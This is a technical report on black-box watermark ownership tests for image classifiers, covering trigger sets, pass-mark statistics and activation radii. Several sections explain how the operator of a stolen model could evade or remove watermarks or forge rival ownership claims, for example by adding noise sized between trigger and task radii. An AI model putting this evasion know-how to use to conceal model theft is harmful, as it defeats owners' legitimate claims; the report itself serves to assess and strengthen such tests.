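# Evading black-box watermark tests in image classifiers: input perturbation, gradient masking and the reliability of ownership claims

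## How a black-box ownership test works

A black-box ownership test checks whether an image-recognition service runs a stolen copy of someone's model. The tester has no access to the model itself and can only send the service pictures and look at its answers. The test works only if the owner, while training the model, also trained it to give secret, preset labels to a small set of special pictures. This hidden behaviour is called a watermark. A service that gives those same labels is probably running the owner's model or one derived from it.

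*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) and *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method in a form that researchers still use. But the owner's pictures have to pass through a service that the suspected thief runs, and the thief can interfere with them on the way.

### Images, boundaries and gradients

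An image classifier is a function that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, and there are ten classes, including airplane and automobile. Every possible picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into labelled regions. A decision boundary is a surface where two labels tie for the highest score, and a picture's label changes when the picture is altered enough to cross one.

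The classifiers in this report are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training uses a loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

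Anyone who has this gradient can use it to fool the network. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε. For changes that small, the rise in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each change multiplied by its gradient. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out, but the effects of these 3,072 small changes add up. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to alter the predicted label and often too faint for a person to notice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who adds nearly invisible changes to photographs of apples until a CIFAR-10 model labels every one "airplane".

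Computing the gradient exactly takes the weights. Someone who sees only a service's answers has to estimate it from repeated queries.

### From trigger images to a match rate

The owner first chooses trigger images and gives each a preset label. Together, the images and labels form the trigger set. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images and drew a class at random for each; one was labeled "automobile". Because the labels are random, a thief who learns a few of the pairs can infer nothing about the others, and an independently trained model should match the labels only by chance.

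During training, Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each trigger image was used about ten times as often as each ordinary one. They also tried four and eight per batch, but two worked best. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts the method to a different family of classifier and repeats the trigger images by copying them in the training data. With N ordinary images, K trigger images and an exposure ratio ρ, each trigger image appears ρN/K times, rounded up. Adi and colleagues' 2018 schedule corresponds to a ρ of 0.02. In the 2026 version, a secret cryptographic key generates both the trigger images and their labels, so the owner can reproduce the whole set from the key.

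The owner then keeps the trigger set secret, but should be able to prove that it existed before they saw the suspect model, because a set produced afterwards could have been tailored to fit. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to each image and each label, which hides the contents from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them. A time-stamped public record of the commitments shows when they were made.

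To test a suspicious service, the owner sends it the trigger images and counts how many come back with the expected label. If the service returns label f(x) for image x, and the trigger set holds K pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), the match rate is the share of pairs for which f(x_k) = y_k. If the match rate is above a set threshold, the tester concludes that the model is a copy. *DeepTracer* (2025) states that any such test must succeed with certainty on the marked model and have a close to zero chance of succeeding on an unmarked one. In the 2018 experiments, marked models matched on 100% of the trigger images, while unmarked models matched on 7% with CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 1% with CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 0% with ImageNet (about a thousand classes).

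The design has two limits. First, most black-box watermarks show only whether a mark is present and carry no message that identifies the owner, according to *EmbTracker* (2026), so something else, such as the sealed envelopes, has to link the mark to a particular person. Second, a test uses up its trigger set, because once the pairs are revealed, the operator can retrain the model on those images. Adi and colleagues accept this where a trusted third party, such as a judge, runs the test. An owner who expects to test in public several times can embed several trigger sets and reveal one each time, but embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy.

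### Why the triggers cost so little accuracy

A network can learn a hundred absurd labels and still perform its main task well. The usual explanation is that large networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have far more weights than the main task requires, and the spare capacity can store exceptions. The exceptions are also few and often far from any image a customer would send, so the decision boundary can bend around them without changing how the network classifies customers' images.

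Adi and colleagues give a formal bound on the marked model's error. If the model errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs outside the trigger set, its total error is at most ε + n/|D|, where n is the number of trigger images and |D| is the number of possible inputs. The second term is negligible because |D| is so large. But the argument assumes that training on the triggers doesn't change how the model classifies other inputs, which a sceptic would question. The measurements are stronger evidence. With the watermark, ordinary accuracy (the share of normal pictures labelled correctly) went from 93.42% to 93.81% on CIFAR-10, from 74.01% to 73.67% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.64% to 66.51% on ImageNet.

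Lee and colleagues later rebuilt eleven watermarking schemes on five datasets. The abstract-image scheme changed ordinary accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on every dataset, but a scheme that inserts "passport" layers into the network reduced it by 4.87 points on CIFAR-100.

### Four kinds of trigger image

Owners can make trigger images in several ways, and the choice affects how easily an operator can disturb them.

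A stamped pattern is a mark placed on normal pictures. In an example from Molloy and colleagues, reproduced in Fritz and Schiele's lecture slides for *High Level Computer Vision* (2019), a photograph of a car gets the label "automobile", but the same photograph with the word "TEST" printed on it gets "airplane". The mark can also be meaningless. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) uses rectangular patches of noise in fixed positions, and a patch changes the label from "Dog" to "Cat". The network tends to learn the stamp as well as the pictures that carried it. On CIFAR-10, 98.6% of stamped pictures that were not in the training data still produced the preset label. The activation region, meaning the set of inputs around a trigger image that still receive the preset label, may therefore be fairly large for a stamp.

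Unrelated, or "out-of-distribution", images come from outside the classifier's subject matter. Examples include the abstract images above and the handwritten digit "1", which Molloy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to label "airplane". Any handwritten "1" would trigger that watermark, so a customer could accidentally set it off by submitting one.

An owner can use the model's gradient to make adversarially perturbed images for the test. Boenisch (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes a scheme by Le Merrer and colleagues that collects pictures close to a decision boundary. Half are adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, and half are pictures that it only just gets right. The owner then trains the model a little further until it labels all of them correctly. For example, if a faint perturbation makes the model label a car "truck",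 the extra training makes it label the perturbed car "automobile" again, which is the preset label. The mark therefore depends on other people's models still getting the perturbed car wrong. Adi and colleagues object that it is unclear when adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. Boenisch also reports a concern that many developers now train their models to resist adversarial perturbations, so an independently trained model could be mistaken for a marked one.

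The remaining kind, often called semantic, uses a natural object or feature present in the scene. The nearest concrete case comes from sabotage rather than ownership protection. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, recount an example from Gu and colleagues in which a saboteur trains a self-driving car's classifier to label a speed-limit sign as 90 miles per hour when it has a sticky note on it. An owner could plant a harmless equivalent and use photographs of the object as trigger images.

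All four kinds can look like adversarial examples from the outside, since an unusual image produces an unexpected label. Hitaj and Mancini distinguish them by origin. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that training left by accident, while someone deliberately built in the response to a trigger image.

### Who controls what

Before release, the owner controls the data, the network's design and the training. *Explanation as a Watermark*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, describes the usual position after a theft, in which the owner can submit inputs to the suspect service and read its output but cannot see the suspect model's weights or design. Some services return a probability for every class. Others return only the predicted class, and this label-only access makes testing harder because the owner cannot tell whether a preset label that was not predicted came a close second or last.

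The operator has the stolen weights, can compute gradients freely, and controls the system around the model. In the set-up that Hitaj and Mancini describe, every query arrives at a gateway, where the operator can decide how to handle it before returning an answer. If A is what the gateway does to the image, M is the model, and R is what the gateway does to the answer, then an owner who sends x receives R(M(A(x))). The owner trained the model so that M(x_k) = y_k, but this does not guarantee that R(M(A(x_k))) = y_k.

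The operator still has to run a service worth paying for. A gateway that cannot tell trigger images from customers' pictures has to treat both alike, so every alteration risks spoiling ordinary answers. Lee and colleagues account for this when they score attacks that alter the model, disregarding any that lowers ordinary accuracy by more than five points. Their attacker has the stolen model and half of a test set, but neither the original training data nor the trigger set. An adaptive attacker also knows which watermarking method the owner used, but not the triggers. This second attacker seems the right opponent to plan for, since the methods are public and an insider who can leak a model can presumably also leak the name of its watermarking method.

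### Evasion, removal and rival claims

Evasion means making the test fail while the watermark stays in the model. The operator changes A or R, for example by blurring every incoming picture or returning a random label when a query looks suspicious. Removal means changing M so that the model no longer contains the watermark. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which is further training on fresh pictures.

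The evidence on removing watermarks is mixed. Adi and colleagues found that when triggers were present from the start of training, the match rate stayed roughly the same after several kinds of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used a different method, which added images labelled by the stolen model itself. The match rate for abstract-image triggers fell to 60% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on CIFAR-100, but stayed at 100% on TinyImageNet.

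Evasion and successful removal can produce the same low match rate in the owner's test. A court could tell them apart by obtaining the model file and querying it directly, because the watermark would still be detectable only if it had been evaded rather than removed.

The operator can also forge a rival claim, even if the owner's test still succeeds, by producing a second trigger set and saying that the model was always theirs. They can train new triggers into the stolen model or, without changing the model, compute perturbed pictures that it gives convenient labels, like the apples above. Shao and colleagues note that pictures the model naturally gets wrong may be enough. Dated commitments help because an operator who first saw the model after stealing it can only commit to triggers after that date. Lee and colleagues propose that a judge ask each side for an equally accurate model with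 no watermark, which only the true owner should be able to supply. This is sensible, but the owner may not have such a model. Adi and colleagues got their most robust watermarks by including the triggers from the start of training, and an owner who does the same has no unmarked model unless they train one separately.

The literature uses "evasion" in two senses. Hitaj and Mancini use it for defeating an ownership test, as do Lee and colleagues, while Boenisch calls much the same thing "suppression". Elsewhere in machine-learning security, an "evasion attack" is an ordinary adversarial perturbation aimed at the classifier's main task, and Fritz and Schiele use the phrase that way in slides that also cover watermarking. In that kind of attack an outsider alters an image to fool the model's operators, whereas in an ownership test the operators alter the image themselves, hoping to fool the outsider.

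## Choosing the number of triggers and the pass mark

An independently trained model will match a few triggers by chance, and a stolen copy that someone has tampered with may miss many. The tester therefore has to decide, before sending any queries, how many matches are enough. Boenisch notes that a pass mark set too high misses slightly modified copies, while one set too low flags innocent models. The right pass mark depends on the number of triggers and how often an innocent model would match them, and in the best case the tester can calculate it exactly.

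### The false-alarm rate

Suppose the classifier has C classes, and the owner drew the label of each of the K triggers at random, with every class equally likely. A model built without knowledge of those labels has probability p = 1/C of matching any one trigger. The chance that it matches m or more is the tail of a binomial distribution:

P(M ≥ m) = Σ [K! / (j! (K − j)!)] · pʲ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j = m, m + 1, …, K

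Here pʲ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ is the probability that j particular triggers match and the others don't, and the fraction counts the ways to choose those j triggers. If the pass mark is m matches, the sum is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test flags an independent model.

With ten classes and ten triggers, an independent model matches none of the triggers with probability 34.9%, one with 38.7% and two with 19.4%. The remaining 7.0% is the probability of three or more matches, so a 30% match rate on ten triggers is weak evidence, since about one independent model in fourteen would do as well. With 100 triggers, at least 25 matches would occur by chance only about once in 76,000, even though 25% is a lower match rate. At least 30 matches would occur about once in 41 million. More triggers make the match rate less variable, because the expected number of matches rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, while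 the standard deviation (the typical size of random fluctuations) rises only from 0.95 to 3.

For ten classes, these are the smallest numbers of matches that keep the false-alarm rate below three levels:

| Triggers | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
| 20 | 7 (35%) | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) |
| 50 | 11 (22%) | 14 (28%) | 18 (36%) |
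| 100 | 19 (19%) | 21 (21%) | 28 (28%) |

The extra triggers matter most when the operator has interfered. Suppose tampering leaves each trigger with an independent 40% chance of still matching. With ten triggers and a pass mark of six, the test would detect the copy only 17% of the time. With 100 triggers and a pass mark of 21, it would miss it less than once in ten thousand tests.

More classes also lower the false-alarm rate. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) propose a service that deliberately answers a few queries wrongly, so that any model trained on its answers also learns a watermark. They calculate that with 256 classes and 70 triggers, a tester could accept errors on 80% of the triggers, leaving 14 matches, and still keep the false-alarm rate under 2⁻⁶⁴. With ten classes, an independent model would reach 14 matches out of 70 about once in 114 tests.

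The probability that a flagged service is innocent depends on how many of the tested services run copies, as well as on the false-alarm rate. If a tester screens 1,000 services, ten of which run copies, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false accusations alongside at most ten true ones. Someone screening a whole market therefore needs a much stricter rate than someone testing a single service they already have reason to suspect.

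### Random labels, committed in advance

No real model guesses at random, although the formula may seem to assume that an innocent one does. Networks often favour one class when given strange images. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed ten million random-noise images to a network trained on CIFAR-10. It put 99.6% of them in one class and none in five of the ten classes.

The formula still holds, because the randomness is in the owner's labels, not in the model's answers. A model that labels every abstract image "frog" matches only the triggers the owner labelled "frog", and each trigger had a one-in-ten chance of getting that label. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* makes this argument and tests it on four datasets, with 36,000 trials each, using models that had never learned the triggers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits,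 the formula predicts a false-alarm rate of 0.935% for 11 matches out of 50, and the researchers observed 0.925%. For 14 matches, it predicts about ten false alarms in 36,000 trials. They observed about five on MNIST and about fifteen on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

All this requires the owner to have fixed the labels before seeing the suspect's answers. Otherwise, as Szyller and colleagues explain, someone with access to two models can look for inputs on which they disagree, then present one model's answers as the preset labels. The resulting 100% match rate is not evidence of ownership. In the work on hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each class as one very long vector, the owner prevents this by registering a timestamped hash of the secret key before releasing the model. The hash, a short digest that doesn't reveal the key, commits the owner to every trigger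 image and label because the key generates them all.

There is still a loophole, because the hash doesn't show how many keys the owner tried first. If independent models tend to predict the same class on trigger images, a dishonest owner can search for a key that assigns that class unusually often. About one key in 76,000 gives 25 or more "frog" labels out of 100, so a computer can find one quickly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, suggest that the judge could choose the trigger set instead. That would close the loophole, but the owner would have to involve the judge for every model they release, even if no dispute ever follows.

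### Where the formula fails

Many schemes give every trigger the same label. The labels are then not independent draws, and a thousand triggers may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose the triggers are noise images, the owner picks the shared label at random from ten classes, and an independently trained network puts 99.6% of noise images in one class. The owner has a one in ten chance of picking that class, in which case the network will match nearly every trigger. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 10%, however many triggers there are.

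Separate labels can also lead to mistakes. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, repeatedly hashing a secret key generates a chain of noise-like triggers, and the digits of the owner's digital signature are their labels. They calculate that on CIFAR-10, 14 matches out of 100 are enough for a false-alarm rate below one in ten million. But the calculation sets the expected number of matches at ten, as if every class appeared exactly ten times among the labels. If the digits are effectively random, any given class will appear 14 or more times in about 12% of signatures, and an innocent model that gives nearly every trigger that label would reach the pass mark. The binomial formula also gives a 12% chance of at least 14 matches, and the pass mark would have to be 29 to bring the false-alarm rate below one in ten million.

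The chain lets the owner reveal 20 triggers and keep the rest secret for later tests. Fourteen matches out of 20 would occur by chance about once in 4.6 billion tests.

On stamped photographs, an innocent model's match rate can be above or below 1/C. Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, warn that a conspicuous stamp may trigger the watermark response even in networks that weren't trained on it. With a discreet stamp, an ordinary network usually still gives the object's correct label, so it matches the preset label less often than 1/C. The baseline is highest when the preset label is the correct one, as in Le Merrer and colleagues' scheme, because an innocent model can match by classifying the image correctly.

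### Measuring the baseline

In these cases the tester has to train models for the same task without the watermark and measure how often they match on the triggers. Guo and Potkonjak put this measured rate into the binomial formula in place of 1/C. They used a search procedure to place a stamp where it disturbed one unmarked network least, then tested it on other unmarked networks. Five newly trained networks of a different design matched on 1.15% of the triggers, give or take 0.06 percentage points. They also calculate that halving the baseline match rate makes a false alarm over 25,000 times less likely if the test requires 15 matches out of 20. The reduction is so large because the halved probability applies to each of the 15 matches.

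*ActiveMark* (2025), which watermarks large general-purpose vision models, uses a similar formula with a general probability r that each bit of a hidden message matches. It then sets the most lenient threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit.

The tester needs to know how much the match rate varies between models, as well as its average. With fixed labels, a model that leans towards the preset label on one trigger will probably do so on many others. An average of 10% could mean ten matches out of 100 from every model, or 100 matches from one model in ten and none from the rest. The binomial formula uses only the average, so it gives the same result in both cases.

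Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, measured this variation. They generated 100 trigger sets for each scheme, ran them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, and fitted a normal distribution to the results. For a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, the pass marks were 7% for photographs with a stamped mark, 15% for abstract images with random labels, 49% for photographs overlaid with noise, and 53% for Le Merrer and colleagues' scheme. The binomial formula with a match rate of 1/C requires 16 matches out of 100, which is close to the 15% for abstract images but far too low for photographs overlaid with noise.

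Thirty models are too few to establish a much stricter false-alarm rate. If a pass mark flags none of 30 independent models, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 models with no false alarms. A fitted curve can estimate lower rates, but only by assuming the shape of the distribution where there is no data. An owner who commits to random labels in advance doesn't need to test so many models.

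Measurements should also use models that played no part in choosing the triggers. *DeepTracer* gives all its triggers one label, the class that an unmarked model is least likely to predict for them, and discards any trigger that an unmarked model already matches. It reports a match rate of 0% for an unmarked Fashion-MNIST model, compared with 12.62% for abstract images. But filtering guarantees a 0% match rate on the model used to filter, so a tester should repeat the measurement on other unmarked models.

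A dishonest owner can defeat even a timestamped commitment. Liu and colleagues computed perturbed images that fooled several of their own models at once, without access to the model they meant to accuse. When they used these images as triggers in Adi and colleagues' scheme, independent CIFAR-10 models matched on 94% to 99% of them. Amazon's Rekognition service matched on 68%, above 59%, the strictest pass mark they had calculated for that task. They propose that the judge train several independent models, run the triggers on them, and reject the claim if the test flags all of those models.

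### High and low pass marks

Some schemes require nearly all the triggers to match. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019), for example, uses a threshold "close to 1". Lukas and colleagues found no method for setting a pass mark in the papers they surveyed, so they derived their own. Choi and colleagues use a threshold probability of 0.01 to judge whether a watermark has survived an attack, and recommend values between 0.01 and one in a million, depending on the security required.

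Liu and colleagues describe three pass marks that a judge can set from known models: the highest match rate among independent models, the lowest among copies, or an average over both groups. For Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, these came to 10%, 48% and 29%. The first makes evasion hard but may flag an independent model that scores slightly higher than the ones the judge trained. The second protects independent models but makes evasion easier for the operator of a stolen one.

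The pass mark greatly affects how many triggers an evader must spoil. Suppose an untouched copy matches all 100 triggers in a ten-class test. If the pass mark is fixed at 90 matches, the evader needs to spoil only 11 triggers. If it is 21, for a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, they have to spoil 80, which brings the copy close to the ten matches expected by chance. The pass mark also matters for removal attacks. Lee and colleagues' attack left match rates of 60% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on CIFAR-100, both below a 90% pass mark. Yet with 100 classes and 100 random labels, 26 matches would occur by chance with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹.

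If the labels are random and the owner committed to them in advance, a pass mark based on the false-alarm rate is a better choice than a high one such as 90%. The main argument for a high pass mark is that it makes false claims harder, but Liu and colleagues' own results weaken this argument, since their forged triggers scored 94% or more on models that nobody had stolen. A 90% mark would have accepted those claims and rejected a genuine claim that scored 60%.

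The tester should still report the number of matches and its probability under chance along with the verdict. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, one attack on a CIFAR-10 model left a match rate whose probability they calculated as 0.012. That narrowly fails at their threshold of 0.01 but would pass at the 0.05 that Lukas and colleagues used.

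## How far a trigger image can be altered before it stops working

An operator who leaves the model unchanged has to move a trigger image across a decision boundary to make it fail. A gateway that cannot recognise triggers has to alter customers' images too, so the outcome depends on whether triggers lie closer to a boundary than ordinary images do. If they do, some alteration will break the triggers without changing most customers' answers, but if they lie further away, the operator will ruin the service before the test fails.

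### The activation region and its radius

The activation region of a trigger image is the set of inputs around it that still receive the preset label. For a CIFAR-10 model, this region has 3,072 dimensions, and its boundary may be far from the trigger in one direction and very close in another. An operator who can compute the direction to the nearest point on the boundary only has to alter the image by that shortest distance.

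Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping*, a paper from a 2024 security conference, define that shortest distance for pictures with a stamp. Their subject is backdoors, which are hidden responses like a watermark's, except that a saboteur plants them. Let x′ be a picture with the stamp on it, S the set of pixel values that the stamp covers, and f(x′) the label that the model returns. The trigger effective radius for this picture is:

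r(x′) = the smallest size of δ for which f(x′ + δ) ≠ f(x′), where δ changes only the values in S

To get a radius for the whole model, they stamp n pictures whose true class is not the preset one and take the average:

r ≈ [r(x′₁) + r(x′₂) + … + r(x′ₙ)] / n

An abstract image consists entirely of trigger, so for that kind S covers every pixel.

The definition does not specify how to measure the size of a change. One option is the largest change to any single pixel value, and another is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the paper's proofs use. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 0.02 gives a size of 0.02 by the first measure and 1.11 by the second. Radii can be compared only if they were calculated with the same measure.

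The average radius can also mislead someone running an ownership test. Suppose 100 triggers have an average radius of 10/255, where 1/255 is one step on the usual 256-level scale for pixel values. If every trigger has that radius, no change of 8/255 can break any of them. If fifty have a radius of 2/255 and fifty have 18/255, the same change can break half. With a pass mark of 21 matches, the owner needs 21 triggers whose radii exceed the largest change the operator can tolerate, however fragile the other 79 are.

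### Estimating the radius

The owner can estimate a radius from two numbers, both easy to compute on their own copy of the model. One is the margin, meaning the gap between the top two class scores. If z_j(x) is the score for class j and y is the label the model returns, the margin is:

g(x) = z_y(x) − the highest score among the other classes

The model keeps returning y as long as g is above zero. For a small change δ, the margin becomes approximately:

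g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Σ δᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the worst case is an adversarial perturbation that moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its gradient. The margin then falls by ε‖∇g(x)‖₁, where ‖∇g(x)‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The label is about to change when this fall equals the margin, which gives the estimate:

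radius ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁

If a model's gradient norm is 100 at each picture, a trigger with a margin of 2 has an estimated radius of 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255, and a normal picture with a margin of 6 has a radius of about 15/255. A worst-case change of 8/255 lowers each margin by about 3.1, which changes the trigger's label but not the normal picture's. If the trigger's margin is 10 instead, its radius is about 26/255, and a worst-case change of 20/255 changes only the normal picture's label.

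| Picture | Margin | Estimated radius | Margin after 8/255 | Margin after 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, small margin | 2 | 5/255 | −1.1 | −5.8 |
| Normal picture | 6 | 15/255 | 2.9 | −1.8 |
| Trigger, large margin | 10 | 26/255 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

Zhu and colleagues note that if a backdoor trigger tolerates less noise than the main task does, a defender can add noise of a size between the two limits to every input, which disables the backdoor and leaves normal predictions unchanged. The operator of a stolen model could do the same to a watermark.

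If a service returns probabilities, the margin can be calculated from them. Classifiers usually convert scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so the ratio between the top two probabilities is e to the power of the margin g. A margin of 2 makes the winning class about seven times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable. But high confidence doesn't guarantee a large radius. If the gradient norm at the large-margin trigger were 500 instead of 100, its radius would be 0.02, the same as for the trigger with a margin of 2.

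The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant up to the boundary, which is rarely exactly true in a neural network. The class with the second-highest score at x may also not be the first to overtake the top class. Replacing the gradient norm at x with the largest norm anywhere nearby gives a conservative radius, within which no change can alter the label. This version also shows why the radius can't be zero when the margin is positive, since a network's scores change continuously with its input.

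Random noise is much less effective than the worst-case change. If the gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 values, randomly moving each value up or down by 8/255 typically shifts the margin by about 0.06, compared with 3.1 for the worst-case change. A trigger with a radius of 5/255 may therefore still work under much stronger random noise.

The radius also depends on which pixels may change. Suppose the gradient norm is 100, of which 40 comes from the stamp. If only the stamp may change, as in Zhu and colleagues' definition, the trigger with a margin of 2 has a radius of 2/40 = 0.05, or about 13/255. An operator who alters the whole picture can break it at 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255. The published definition therefore overstates how robust stamps are, because an operator running a gateway has no reason to alter only one corner.

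### Are memorised triggers fragile?

In *Rethinking the Vulnerability of DNN Watermarking* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues conjectured that the label a network gives a trigger is easier to change than the label it gives an ordinary picture. They reasoned from adversarial examples, in which a small computed change can make a network mislabel even a picture it learned with the correct label. A trigger usually comes from a different source than the rest of the data, and the network gives it the preset label only because the owner forced it to. In their view, this memory is "fragile and could be easily erased".

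Under the estimate above, this holds only if triggers have smaller margins or steeper slopes than ordinary pictures, and an arbitrary label guarantees neither. Training may well give triggers large margins, since Adi and colleagues showed each one to the network about ten times as often as an ordinary picture. But a trigger surrounded by pictures with other labels may need steep slopes. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

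Zhu and colleagues measured radii for ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, including stamped patches, faint overlays and slight warping of the picture. They searched for the smallest change to the trigger that altered the label, using L-BFGS, an optimisation method that follows gradients and estimates how they change. They ran the search on training and test pictures with two network designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The search can miss a smaller change that would also alter the label, so each result is an upper limit on the true radius. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *BELT* that computing the exact distance is an NP-complete problem, which means no efficient method is known.

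The 2023 preprint of *Gradient Shaping* compares each trigger's radius with the smallest change to the same pixels of an unstamped picture that altered its label. The trigger's radius was larger for all ten backdoors, by a factor of 1.97 for a method called SIM and more than 2 for the other nine. The conference version also reports that the radius for BadNet, the plain stamped patch, was always much greater than the main task's. One sentence elsewhere in that version states the opposite, apparently by mistake, since the surrounding argument depends on the trigger's radius being larger.

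This is good evidence that a network can recognise a damaged stamp, but weaker evidence that stamps are sturdier than the main task. If a normal picture and its stamped copy are a distance d apart, the label changes somewhere on the straight line between them, so their radii can't add up to more than d. If the trigger's radius is twice the normal picture's, the normal picture's is at most a third of d. The backdoor itself therefore limits how much the stamped area of a normal picture can change before the label does. The comparison doesn't measure how well normal pictures withstand changes to the whole image.

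Qiu and colleagues approached the question from the other end, looking for the largest change to a trigger that still leaves it working. They turn the answer into a score they call exclusivity:

exclusivity = 1 − (largest working change / largest possible change)^(w√N)

Here w is the range of values a pixel may take and N is the number of pixels in the trigger. A score near 0% means almost any version of the trigger works, and a score near 100% means the model responds only to versions close to the original. Each backdoor's score is an average over 100 pictures. On CIFAR-10, it was 0% for a stamped patch of 6 by 6 random pixels, 0.99% for a faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture, 6.18% for patterns that a second network generates for each picture, and 21.98% for invisible noise tailored to each picture.

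A score of 0% means the stamp still worked after the largest possible change, which moves every pixel value in it to the opposite end of its range. The network had probably learned to respond to something like a harsh patch in that position, largely regardless of the exact pattern. But a 0% score doesn't guarantee a large radius, because a region can stretch to the limits of the pixel range in one direction and still have a boundary close by in another.

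Their noise test is closer to what an operator might do. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13/255, to the inputs of a CIFAR-10 model. Ordinary accuracy fell 25 points, from 94.85% to 69.79%. The stamp's success rate fell only from 99.98% to 90.54%, even though they had trained this model to respond to a narrower range of stamps than usual. Any sensible ownership test would still detect the watermark despite this noise.

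### How much does trigger type explain?

The disagreement arises partly because "trigger" refers to different things. When Wang and colleagues relit pictures to disrupt watermarks, 83% to 97% of unrelated images lost their preset labels, compared with 26% to 56% of stamped pictures and 4% to 6% of semantic triggers. "Memorised" best describes the unrelated images, because a network that learns a hundred abstract pictures with random labels has to store a hundred separate exceptions. A stamp appears on many different pictures (Zhu and colleagues typically stamped 6% of the training set, which is thousands of examples), so the network can learn one rule that covers them all. That rule is likely to have a larger activation region than an exception.

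The "semantic" trigger was an emoji sticker from an earlier attack designed for physical objects, and a sticker is not very different from a stamp. Its low failure rate may have more to do with how the network learned it than with its being classed as semantic.

Trigger type can't be the whole explanation, though, because even stamped pictures did worse than normal ones under relighting. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces, accuracy on normal pictures fell from 85% to 72%, while the match rate for stamped pictures fell from 93% to 50%. Under Qiu and colleagues' noise, normal pictures did worse than stamped ones.

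The most likely reason is that the two alterations change pictures in different directions. Training photographs come with all sorts of lighting, so a network learns to ignore much of it when it recognises a face. The stamp usually has the same pixel values every time, so nothing in training teaches the network to recognise it in shadow. Zhu and colleagues' tests of a stamped patch on CIFAR-10, which altered whole pictures at five levels of severity, fit this explanation. From the mildest level to the strongest, the stamp's success rate fell from 91.2% to 74.6% with brightness changes and from 70.0% to 6.9% with contrast changes. A single radius can't predict both results, because it gives only the distance to the nearest point where the trigger fails. If the explanation is right, an owner could extend the region in a chosen direction by training on triggers altered in that way, which is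 the idea behind several more robust schemes.

The dataset may also matter. Qiu and colleagues' 6 by 6 stamp scored 0% for exclusivity on both CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, but 34% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger pictures. They also used a different network for each dataset, so the cause is uncertain. Still, Zhu and colleagues measured their radii on CIFAR-10, while Wang and colleagues used faces and ImageNet. A stamp with a very wide region on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures and ten classes, may have a narrower one on other datasets.

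Neither general claim holds up. Unrelated images do seem fragile, at least under relighting. Stamps seem sturdy against noise but much less so against changes in lighting or contrast. Owners should test their own triggers before releasing the model by altering the whole picture and comparing the results with those for ordinary pictures altered in the same way.

### What a wide or narrow region costs

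A wide region makes the watermark easier to set off by accident, so the owner has a reason not to make it as wide as possible. Qiu and colleagues list accidental activation as a drawback of sturdy triggers in general. In a watermarked model, it means that customers occasionally get the preset label for a genuine picture. For example, anyone who sends a handwritten "1" to the model that labels it "airplane" will get that wrong answer. A customer who reports such an error may lead the operator to the trigger.

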